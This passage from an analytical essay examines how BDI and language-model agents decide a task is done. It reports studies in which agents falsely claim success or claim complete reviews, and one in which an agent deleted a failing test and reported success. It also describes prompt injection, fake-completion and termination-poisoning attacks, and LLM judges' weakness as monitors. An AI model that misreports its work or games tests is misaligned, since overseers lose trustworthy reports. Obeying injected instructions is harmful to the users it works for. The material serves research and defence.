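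Cariani's main objection is that the rule isn't metareasoning in any interesting sense. The agent measures a couple of features of its surroundings and compares them, and if that counts as reasoning about reasoning, so does every method of deciding whether to reconsider. This is partly a dispute about a word, and a rule can work well even if it is misnamed. But "metareasoning" implies that the agent has weighed the value of thinking against the value of acting, and the two distances alone give little reason to believe that it has. The objection has less force against the 2001 model, which does estimate the value of deliberation but assumes that the agent knows a great deal.

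One might instead have the agent reconsider whenever some other option is sufficiently more desirable overall than its current intention. Cariani rejects this as well, because the agent would have to work out how desirable each option was, and that is most of what deliberation consists of. The override would then cost about as much as the process it was meant to save. Kinny and Georgeff's clock-based policies are cheap, but Cariani finds them too crude, because the passing of time is not in itself a reason to think again. (Cariani also dislikes the word "bold" for an agent that never reconsiders, and prefers "stubborn".)

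Cariani's own proposal is to look at the things that *make* an option desirable, one at a time. In Tileworld these include a hole's points and its distance. Cariani calls such a factor a known determinant if the agent knows it, or has a reliable estimate of it, at little or no cost. The agent reconsiders when an alternative is much better than its current intention on at least one known determinant:

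```
d(alternative) − d(current intention) > threshold for d
```

Each determinant d has its own threshold. The agent compares an alternative only with an intention that settles the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If the agent has not yet settled that question, it has nothing to reconsider and considers the alternative in ordinary deliberation.

In Cariani's worked case, the agent chooses between a 2-point hole four steps away and a 5-point hole six steps away. It deliberates and settles on the 5-point hole. The filter now blocks the 2-point hole, and the agent starts finding tiles. Then a 7-point hole appears in another part of the grid, worth 2 points more than the hole the agent chose. If the agent's threshold for points is less than 2, it reconsiders which hole to fill. Otherwise, it continues with the 5-point hole.

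The subtraction determines only whether the agent should reconsider. After reconsidering, the agent may still choose the 5-point hole, perhaps because the new one is too far away or needs too many tiles. Pollack and Ringuette's rule would have given the same result here, and Cariani presents it as a special case of the new rule. The new rule's advantage is that a designer can add other determinants. For an agent with 99 points, reaching 100 could be a separate determinant, so a nearby 1-point hole could trigger reconsideration when its points alone would not.

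The proposal is more flexible than the earlier rules and should still take little computation. It is less clear how well it works, because Cariani offers no simulations and says comparisons with the alternatives are urgently needed. A designer would also have to choose the determinants and set a threshold for each, and an agent with many determinants might find that nearly every new option was much better in some respect.

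False information about the current target can trigger this rule too. If the agent believes that its 5-point hole has vanished, it values that hole at zero, and even the 2-point hole now beats it by 2. Cariani's rule limits the agent to facts it can check easily, and in many settings such facts are also easy to fake. A refund agent can read "closed" in a case file far more quickly than it can confirm a payment with the bank, and a forger can write it just as quickly. Cariani does require that the agent's estimates be reliable, but estimates that are reliable among honest colleagues may not be reliable when someone is trying to mislead the agent.

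A completion belief has a more drastic effect in Cariani's formal model, where a condition that the agent must bring about to carry out its intentions is a live goal only while the agent is less than certain that it holds. Suppose the refund agent intends to tell the customer that the money has arrived, which requires the money to have arrived. The refund is still a live goal if the agent is 99 percent sure that this has happened, but at 100 percent it is no longer live, and the agent stops looking for ways to make the refund.

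An agent may become certain that it has achieved its goal without being deceived, although such certainty seems hard for a deceiver to produce. In Cariani's model, the agent updates its probabilities on the consequences of each action it has carried out. If its designer had listed the refund as a consequence of sending the payment request, the agent would become certain of the refund on sending the request, as a CANPLAN2 agent would. An agent that revises its probabilities only by conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence, can never become less than certain of something once its probability has reached 1, so it would remain sure that it had paid even if the customer wrote every day to complain.

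## How language-model agents decide they are finished, and how often they are wrong

The refund agents described so far stop according to rules that a programmer wrote and can inspect. A shop building one in 2026 would probably base it on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Its program may have no equivalent of the belief refunded(O), which ended the AgentSpeak agent's work. The agent stops when the model writes something that ends the run, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens before the task is finished.

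### How the loop ends

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the runtime, has to turn that text into actions. In a common design, the two work in a loop:

```
1. The runtime sends the model its context: the instructions, the task
   and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a reply.
3. If the reply requests a tool, the runtime runs the tool, adds the
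   result to the context and goes back to step 1.
4. If the reply requests no tool, the runtime delivers it and stops.
```

For the coat refund, the context starts with the shop's instructions and the customer's request. The model retrieves and reads the order record, then calls the payment tool to send $60. The tool returns "ok". The model could now check the payment's status. If it instead writes "Your refund is on its way", the run ends because that message contains no tool call.

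No step in this loop checks whether the customer has the money. In each run, the model has to infer this from its context, which contains the shop's instructions, the customer's messages and the replies of every tool. This text varies considerably in reliability, and an outsider may have written some of it. In a CANPLAN2 program, by contrast, the programmer decides which events may add the belief that the refund is complete.

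Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks end this loop. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model produces. In some, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the signal is a reply without a tool request, as above. Others look for a set phrase announcing that the task is done, or give the model a special tool for handing in its final answer. Three frameworks leave the decision to the runtime, which follows its own record of the task or stops after a fixed number of rounds. (The documentation of the remaining framework did not settle the matter.)

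An agent that stops when the model requests no tool resembles an AgentSpeak event-goal, which ends when the plan has no steps left. This rule can't distinguish a model that has finished from one that has given up or has stopped to ask the customer a question. Other signals are slightly more informative, but *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) points out that a "done" message, a checklist marked "approved" or a second model's favourable opinion need not identify the observation it is based on. For example, a refund agent may report that it is done after reading the bank's records or after reading only the word "ok".

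Wang and colleagues give an example from a simulated phone company. The task was to bring a customer's connection up to at least 200 megabits per second, and the measured speed was 27.5. The model called its "done" function, and the runtime stopped.

### A task in the prompt is not yet a commitment

The design of such an agent often doesn't settle whether it is blind, single-minded or open-minded. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older cognitive architectures, including BDI, with language-agent systems available by July 2026. They argue that a field naming the agent's task is a commitment in the BDI sense only if the runtime also records why the commitment remains active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it.

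The instruction "refund the coat" contains no such record. The model might stop because of the "ok", because it doubts that the card works, or because the customer has changed the subject, and it might respond differently on another run. One can work out from the older agents' axioms which forged messages would stop them, but for this model somebody would have to try the messages.

A designer could write release conditions into the prompt, for example by telling the model not to stop until the bank confirms the payment. This may well help, but the model still has to interpret the condition and judge whether the context meets it. Fan and Lan similarly distinguish storing a state from having a rule that acts on it. They found research systems that combine language models with explicit BDI control, but none with a reusable mechanism for managing a commitment from start to finish. Their classification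 is provisional because only one coder had applied it.

The agent's beliefs are also harder to locate and correct. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast language models with older knowledge-based systems. Those systems have a "Tell" operation that adds a statement to a store of beliefs and can resolve contradictions with existing ones. A language model has no real equivalent. A fact in its context affects the current session, but changing what the model has learned requires further training.

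The nightly comparison with the bank's ledger could delete a false belief from a CANPLAN2 program. With a language-model agent, it would only add text to a context that still contained the agent's own statement that the refund was on its way, and the model would have to work out which of the two to rely on.

### How often agents report success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success, an agent's report that a task is complete when the system's state shows that it is not. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent talks to simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company and uses the company's tools. A program then checks whether the system is in the state the task called for.

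Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models, and 1,730 of those runs failed. A program classified the failures by searching the agent's last message for typical phrases. In 616 failures, or 36%, the agent claimed to have completed an action. In 753, the agent either admitted that it could not finish or passed the customer to a person, and the other 361 were unclear. Human labels matched the program's in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

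These percentages are shares of the *failures*, and false successes made up 6% of all runs. A shop would probably care more about how often an agent is wrong when it says it has finished. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with such a claim, about 7% of all such claims were false.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

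The share also varied by setting, from nearly half for the airline and the shop to only 3% for the phone company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This fits the joint commitment that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes proposed for the convoy. But the evidence comes from only one setting with 15 false successes, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status (75.8%).

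That figure needs some care, as Advani left out runs with no recorded status and also two of the four agent designs, because those two record "success" whenever they finish. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and their individual rates ran from 67% to 89%. The overall range of 13% to 89% combines this benchmark with another that used different models and kinds of task.

AppWorld gives some idea of how the error arises. In typical false successes, the agent looked up payments or songs repeatedly, changed nothing and then recorded success. False successes made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely recorded success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. An agent may have less reason to check its work when a task looks simple.

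### Why a second model often misses it

One safeguard is to have another language model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tried five such judges on the tau2-bench runs, with five different prompts. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

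Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best score, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message, compared with 0.58 when it could read that message. Giving judges the full task specification did not raise the best score. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current ones may do better.

The judges apparently took confident language as evidence of success. Advani compared false successes with admitted failures, and the judges rated the admitted failures as much more likely to have failed, although the agent had failed in both. Such a monitor would tend to flag the refund agent that says it could not reach the payment company and pass the one that falsely says the money is on its way.

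Simple statistical classifiers based on the words and word pairs in a run scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks they had not seen in training. They too rely on surface features, and they scored no more than 0.70 when trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse. They had learned how false successes tend to be worded in one business, which helps in choosing runs to inspect but does not establish whether the agent completed a task such as issuing a refund.

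Advani's other comparisons exaggerate the classifiers' lead. When each flagged a tenth of its runs, the classifier reportedly caught 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. But judging from the published precision figures, about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge could catch at most about a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the runs.

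On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. However, that test set contained only failed runs, some where the agent falsely reported "success" and some where it correctly reported "fail". A judge that correctly rated every run as incomplete would not have ranked one group above the other, and would have scored about 0.5. The evidence against judges therefore comes mainly from tau2-bench.

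Judges do even worse when they have to explain a failure. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify what went wrong in a failed run, with stopping too early as one of the possible answers. The best model, GPT-5.1, was right 18% of the time.

### Reaching the goal and reporting it

Most benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents give one mark for success. An agent that never turns on a lamp gets the same mark as one that turns it on, fails to notice and wanders off. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, designed a test called VIGIL that separates the two. An agent moves around a simulated house, sees one camera image per step and receives no message about whether its actions worked. It has to end each episode with a report, such as "success" or, if the task is to check a lamp, "on" or "off". The test gives two scores:

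```
W = 1 if the goal condition holds when the episode ends
B = 1 if the goal condition holds and the agent ended with a correct report
```

The difference between W and B is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not correctly report it. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes and analysed ten of them closely. Four of the ten illustrate the range:

| Model | Reached the goal (W) | Reached it and reported it (B) | Most notable error |
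|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report in 24.6% of episodes |
| **Doubao Seed 1.8** | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report in 37.2% |
| **InternVL3.5-38B** | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report in 66.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report in 69.9% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao correctly reported reaching it more than twice as often. Claude Sonnet 4's scores for reaching the goal and correctly reporting it were close because it readily reported success whether or not it had reached the goal, and it seldom had a real success to leave unreported.

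When agents correctly reported that they had finished, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the goal condition first held, depending on the model. These averages exclude runs in which the agent never reported, so they show only that correct reports tended to be prompt.

For each of the ten models, between 65% and 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any object that mattered. Unlike a refund agent that sends a request and misreads "ok", these agents had done nothing that could have looked like finishing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end the episode, but say that their test cannot distinguish these explanations.

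In a further experiment, agents received feedback after each action on whether an object had been out of reach or the path blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached and correctly reported 13 percentage points more of its goals. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting. Its B score rose by less than one point, so the feedback did little to improve its ability to recognise success.

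### Carrying on after success

The opposite error is unnoticed success, in which an agent reaches its goal and keeps going. Bi and colleagues list it as a separate failure from stopping too early. In VIGIL, InternVL3.5-38B met the goal condition in 399 episodes, but in 201 of these it used up its remaining steps without reporting that it had finished. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. That does little harm in a simulation, but an agent that handles refunds could do more by issuing the same one twice.

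Some newer models also seem slow to recognise completion, at least in what they report. Wang and colleagues had customer-service agents on tau2-bench end each message with a tag for the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation and checking the state of the system.

GPT-5.5 usually named its current stage correctly before it started acting and after it finished, but in the middle of a task it was right in at most 12% of cases. It mostly named a stage it had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, after the researchers removed some formatting around its tags, but only 48% of the time after completion. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. When these three models were wrong about a completed task, they always named an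 earlier stage.

This caution may be more sensible than the scores suggest. The models rarely used the "completed" tag before the customer indicated that the problem was solved. The benchmark could read the state of the phone line directly, but the agent may have had good reason to wait for the customer. Cohen and Levesque's agent would also keep its goal if it was merely unsure. Waiting perhaps leads to an unnecessary question, which does much less harm than telling a customer that a dead line works.

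### Claims by current coding agents

Agents' caution about the last step of a customer's request has not carried over to long, tedious work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, to review collections of files for tasks such as a security audit and a check on whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files would have fitted into each model's context. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

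By this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. They claimed to have reviewed everything in 409 of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had touched every file missed 32%. Someone relying on the agents' reports would not have known about this difference.

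Smyth and colleagues identify overclaiming by comparing an agent's report with the record of its actions, whereas Advani identified false success by comparing the report with the state of the system. An agent can therefore overclaim even when its conclusion is true. For example, a refund agent might correctly report that a customer has the money but falsely say that it checked the bank's records.

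The rates are high partly because Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered collections of files, after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. It appears to be rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. That figure covers only severe cases and includes sessions with nothing tedious to skip, so the rate on long reviews could be much higher.

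### Mistaken belief or knowing misreport

An agent that wrongly writes "refund complete" may believe the refund went through, or it may have registered that the payment failed and written the sentence anyway. The commitment axioms explain why the mistaken agent stops, but not why the other does. An agent that knows the refund failed does not meet the release condition BEL(φ), so either it dropped its goal for some other reason or refunding the customer was never quite its goal. Clearer evidence about the payment would correct the mistaken agent but might have no effect on the other.

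The most direct evidence is what the agent writes in its reasoning before it reports. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent asked to update a set of software tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. This is hard to describe as a mistake about whether the test had been converted, though the agent may have thought the test too minor to mention. The absence of such an admission is much weaker evidence, because models do not always write down what influenced them.

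The record of the agent's actions is weaker evidence. In the file reviews, each agent's transcript showed which files it had opened, so the agent could have known that its claim was false. But it may not have checked the transcript, and could have lost track. An agent that delegates work may also pass on other agents' false claims in good faith. Smyth and colleagues cite documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can repeat its subagents' claims without verifying them. The researchers deliberately define overclaiming so that it requires no judgement about intent.

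Wang and colleagues took a tool away from agents that still needed it and, at the same time, assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of cases in which agents reported the task as completed rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was no closer to completion. Evidence of completion therefore cannot explain the rise. The result does not show that the agents were lying, since an agent whose last step now belongs to another system may reasonably think that its own part is over.

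A sharper test would stop an agent just before its final report and make two copies of its context. One copy would write the report. The other would answer a neutral question, such as which files it had not opened, without being able to look again. If the second copy listed unopened files and the first claimed a complete review, the report misrepresented information that was available to the agent. If both copies said that no files were left unopened, an honest mistake would be more likely.

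An agent may also claim completion out of habit, which falls between error and deceit. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training might produce this habit. Graders who see only a convincing summary may reward it whether or not the work was done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so nothing taught them to distinguish finishing from saying they had finished. A model trained in either way might write "complete" at the end of a run without representing the task as either complete or incomplete. That would fit the behavior of the VIGIL agents that reported success before they had done anything.

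Smyth and colleagues did not test these explanations, but OpenAI has blamed graders of this kind for false claims by its earlier model o3. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 94% of their incomplete file reviews were still misleading.

### Whether these agents believe anything

Bădică and colleagues think it relatively clear that language models do not have beliefs or desires in the human sense. They leave open whether the models have mental states of some other kind, but recommend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework as a way to structure agents whether or not they do.

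For the argument about deception, an agent has a completion belief if something in its context or internal workings responds to information about whether the goal has been achieved, and makes the agent stop when that information indicates success. A thermostat meets this condition, and a warm cup held against its sensor will make it turn off the heating in a cold room. If false information can make a refund agent stop in the same way, the customer goes unpaid whether or not the agent has a mind.

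This reading has to be tested, because an agent can do well without using the information one would expect. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) studied agents that play text games about household tasks. The strongest agent still won 75% of new games after they blanked out every observation, partly because the game's list of permitted actions gave away the same facts. A designer who protected only the observations would have left that list unprotected. The agent's behaviour did depend on what it was told, since its success rate fell by 27 percentage points when it was given a false location for an object.

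The same agent almost never retried an action that the game reported as failed. It therefore responds to information about the world but lacks the inclination to try again that Bratman's account expects of an agent with intentions. Intention can also be defined functionally. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of how intentional an agent's behaviour was in an uncertain environment, to help decide responsibility after an accident. Any such measure would have to account for what the agent had been told. Otherwise, a refund agent that stopped because of a forged receipt would seem never to have intended the refund.

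The functional reading does not establish that an agent has one settled view of its task. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 completed the task although both of its progress tags along the way indicated that it had not yet acted. Something other than what produced the tags apparently guided its actions. A language model is not guaranteed to meet Rao and Georgeff's requirements of consistency and self-knowledge, so their theorems do not directly apply, and an agent's statement that it is unsure whether the customer has been paid may not predict whether it will stop.

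## Deceiving an agent about completion

In most of those studies, nobody was trying to fool the agent. Someone who wants a customer to go unpaid can choose which message to fake and when the agent will read it, rather than wait for the agent to make a mistake.

### What counts as deception

One dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) objects that this is too broad. For example, Steffi truthfully tells Paul that there is a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks the talk is on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers hold that Steffi has misled Paul without deceiving him, because deception has to be intentional. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

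This definition of deception covers anything that can have beliefs. Lying is narrower because, on the traditional account, people can lie only to someone they believe is a person, which excludes robots. A forger who knows that the refund agent is a program therefore can't lie to it, but may still deceive it.

Suppose that the customer is still waiting for the $60, but the agent stops because a bug in the payment tool made it believe the money had arrived. The shop has to fix the bug whether or not this counts as deception. Since nobody intended the false belief, the tool has misled the agent without deceiving it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) would disagree, because they hold that a person who believes a social robot cares about them is being deceived even if no one meant them to believe it.

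A clear example is a forged receipt that convinces an agent that a refund has arrived when it hasn't. "Deceive" is a success verb, so if the agent checks with the bank and keeps pursuing the refund, the forger has only tried to deceive it. The forger also fails if the real refund happens to arrive the same morning, because the agent's belief is then true.

A deceiver can mislead an agent with a true statement. Suppose a clerk at the payment company tells the agent that the company sent this customer $60 today. The company did send the money, but for a hat. The clerk means the agent to conclude that the coat refund is complete, and it does. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night.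 An agent that verified every sentence it received could therefore still stop too early.

For artificial agents, "intentionally" and "believe" need definitions that somebody can test. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, set out an account that Francis Rhys Ward and others proposed in 2023:

```
S deceives T about φ if:
  1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action
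  2. T believes φ, and φ is false
  3. S does not believe that φ is true
```

Here T believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. An AgentSpeak program that stops when its plan runs out would stop in either case, so it has no belief about the refund that a forger could make false. This definition also implies that an agent has no false beliefs about what it directly observes. The refund agent observes a receipt and not the customer's account, so a forged receipt can give it a false belief about the refund.

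Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway. But he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

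The forger passes this test, because if the agent were certain to stop without paying, the forger would not need to forge a receipt. A technician who leaves the payment tool in test mode to save ten minutes fails it, because the technician would want to save the ten minutes whatever the agent did. Ward and colleagues also count the necessary steps towards an intended outcome as intended, so a forger who intends the agent to stop also intends the false belief that makes it stop.

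The three conditions are a little too broad, since the first concerns T's decision and none of them requires S to have caused the belief. Suppose a supervisor knows that the tool is faulty and moves the agent to a busier queue. The agent goes, still believing that it has refunded the coat. The supervisor meets all three conditions without having caused that belief. Starace and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition of a deceptive algorithm, which must cause its target to accept the false proposition.

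An agent cannot be both S and T at the same time, because the second condition would require it to believe φ and the third would require it not to. So a CANPLAN2 agent that records the refund as complete when it sends the request has made an error but has not deceived itself. A language-model agent may be harder to classify, because it can leave notes for a later session. If it writes "refund complete" in one session without believing it, then reads the note in the next session and stops, the two sessions can together meet the second and third conditions. This would be deception only if the agent wrote the note in order to influence the later session, and an agent that writes such notes out of habit does not have that aim.

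One amendment to the traditional definition of deception drops the requirement that the deceiver believe the statement is false. Under this amendment, if Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, he deceives her if it turns out to be dangerous. Similarly, a colleague who tells the refund agent that a case is settled, without having looked, would deceive the agent if the case was still open.

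The other amendment counts intentionally keeping someone in a false belief as deception. So even if a faulty tool caused the original error, a deceiver only has to intercept the customer's complaint, which may be the one thing that would correct the agent.

Some writers on AI drop the requirement of intention. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), looks at whether the false belief leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the system. Suppose a payment company tunes its software to settle refunds quickly, and the software learns to report them as paid two days early. Both definitions would probably count this as deception, though nobody at the company wanted to fool the shop's agent. These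 definitions are useful for finding such systems, but the traditional definition, which requires intention, is more informative for the shop's own defences. Unlike a bug, an opponent who intends the agent to stop will look for a way round each new check.

### Influencing a goal through beliefs

A forger makes a fake receipt because telling the agent to stop may not work. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi built a theory of autonomy around this point. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) describes a "double filter" that protects an agent against influence from others. The agent considers whether information is relevant and credible before believing it, and adopts another agent's goal only when this serves its own interests. Others can influence its goals only by changing what it believes.

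Castelfranchi's later work, *Reasons* (1996), gives the beliefs that support a goal a crucial role in its revision. In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007), Castelfranchi and Paglieri trace how beliefs help turn desires into intentions. On this view, getting an autonomous agent to drop a goal requires changing a belief that supports it, and the belief that the goal is still unachieved is an obvious target.

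Castelfranchi adds that beliefs are not negotiable, meaning that promises and threats cannot change them. If someone offers the refund agent $1,000 to drop the case, the agent may believe that dropping it would pay, and that could change its goals. But the offer is not evidence that the customer has received the refund. To make the agent believe that, the briber would need something that looked like evidence.

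A forged report that the refund has gone through changes the agent's goals in the same way as an honest colleague's report. If the shop blocked this kind of influence, the agent would also ignore real completions, so the shop has to rely on the agent to judge what is credible.

Someone with access to the agent's program could avoid that judgement by writing refunded(O) into its store of beliefs. Some philosophers would not call this deception. If Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain, they say, Andrew hasn't deceived him, because deception has to work through evidence. The distinction is useful to a designer because judging evidence better won't prevent tampering, and restricting who can write to the store won't stop a forged receipt from fooling the agent. The distinction is less clear for language models, which receive evidence, memories and instructions in one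 stream of text.

### What the deceiver falsifies

An agent's belief that it has completed a goal depends on what it believes about its past actions, the state of the world and what would count as success. A deceiver can mislead the agent about any of these.

| What the deceiver falsifies | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| **The reported state of the world** | A forged receipt shows $60 on the customer's card | Asking the bank |
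| **The record of what the agent did** | A false log entry shows that the agent sent the payment yesterday | The payment company's own list of requests |
| **The standard of success** | A bogus policy note tells the agent that a refund is complete once the payment company accepts the request | The shop's original instructions |

A false record can deceive even an agent that distrusts outsiders, because the agent may trust its own log more than other sources. Falsifying a record also takes less work than forging a receipt if the agent assumes that whatever it sent arrived.

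A deceiver who changes the standard for completion can make an agent stop too early even when the agent has every fact about the payment right. The agent knows that the company has accepted the request and that the money hasn't arrived, but it is wrong about what its task requires, so asking the bank won't correct its mistake. A deceiver can also raise the standard so that an agent keeps working after it has finished its task.

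All of these leave the agent trying to refund the customer. An attacker who uses prompt injection usually wants to replace that goal. The attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads for its work, such as a web page or an email. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define it as altering the data for a user's task so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead. Their example is a job applicant who adds text to a résumé, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the screening program to approve it.

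The screening program has taken on a new task because it read an instruction to do so. It need not believe that it has finished assessing the résumé, or that the applicant is qualified. An agent with Castelfranchi's second filter would not adopt a task just because it read an instruction, and the success of prompt injection suggests that language models lack a reliable version of this filter. Some injected instructions rely on a false belief, such as that they come from the shop's manager, but that belief is about who is giving orders, not whether the refund is complete.

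One way to tell these cases apart is to give the agent convincing evidence that the customer doesn't have the money. If a forged receipt or a false log entry stopped the agent, it should resume work on the refund. If someone altered its standard of success, it would accept the evidence but still consider the refund complete. If someone replaced its goal, it would have no reason to return to the refund.

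### Fake completion

One class of prompt injection combines a false report of completion with a new goal. In a fake completion attack, the attacker adds a made-up reply to the data, to suggest that the model has already done the user's task, and follows it with the attacker's instruction. Liu and colleagues included it in a 2023 benchmark of five attacks and ten models. They used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and let each serve both as the user's task and as the attacker's, which gave 49 combinations. The score measures how well the model performed the attacker's task, averaged over those combinations. For GPT-4, then a leading model, the results were:

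| How GPT-4 received the attacker's task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Added to the data with nothing else | 0.62 |
| After text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions | 0.65 |
| After special characters, such as a line break | 0.66 |
| After a fake completion | 0.70 |
| After a combination of these | 0.75 |
| Given openly, with no attack | 0.76 |

GPT-4 scored only 0.76 on these tasks when given them openly, so 0.70 is close to the most an attack could achieve. Liu and colleagues conclude that telling a model its task is complete works better than telling it to ignore the task.

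But the attack scored 0.62 without any mention of completion, so replacing the goal seems to account for most of its success. The extra 0.08 from adding a fake reply does not show that GPT-4 believed it had finished. The reply may have helped only because it looked like the end of one exchange and the start of another. Researchers could test this with a fake reply that reported failure. If it worked equally well, the false report of success would not explain the gain.

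Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences and found none of them sufficient. Paraphrasing the data before the model read it cut the combined attack's average score from 0.75 to about 0.21. But it also hurt performance on some tasks when there was no attack. GPT-4's score for correcting grammar fell from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because the paraphrase had changed the sentences it was supposed to correct.

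Their best detector gave the model an instruction with a known answer alongside the suspect data, and flagged the data if the model didn't return that answer. For each of the user's tasks, it missed at most 12% of combined attacks on average across the attacker's tasks. But it missed 86% of fake completions when the user's task was grammar correction and the attacker's was sentiment analysis.

These were mostly single replies by models that are now old. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) extended the same class of attack to agents that use tools, including attacks that plant text in an agent's memory. *Robustness via Referencing* (2025), which proposes having the model identify the instruction it is carrying out, still includes fake completion among its attacks. If the model has to link each answer to an instruction, the surrounding program can discard answers to instructions the user never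 gave. This addresses attacks that replace the goal, but it would not stop a forged receipt, which contains no instruction and affects how the agent carries out the user's instruction.

### Keeping an agent from finishing

An attacker may instead keep the agent from noticing that it has succeeded, so that it carries on working, perhaps to run up the shop's computing bill. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this termination poisoning in *LoopTrap*.

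Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who can plant text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's reply, but cannot see the agent's instructions, change its code or adjust the text during a run. They devised ten strategies. Some give the agent false reports of its progress or add stages to the task. Others cite a made-up authority that demands more checking, make each check depend on another, or praise the agent and urge it to continue.

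Xu and colleagues tested these strategies on eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. Each model did 3,000 runs, five for every combination of task and strategy. They simulated the tools' replies so they could not mistake a broken website for an effect of the attack.

On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps as usual, so a six-step task would take about 14. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o-mini. These model averages come from the paper's table of results, but its text names different models as the most and least vulnerable. Agents were harder to delay when they could verify an answer objectively. With the invented authority, they took 3.58 times as many steps on technology questions and 1.68 times as many on mathematics.

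Praise was the most effective strategy on average, at 2.71. This doesn't fit Castelfranchi's picture of an autonomous agent, because praise kept the agents working even though it isn't evidence that a task is unfinished. Either the agents treated praise as information about the task, or it changed their behavior without changing their beliefs about completion.

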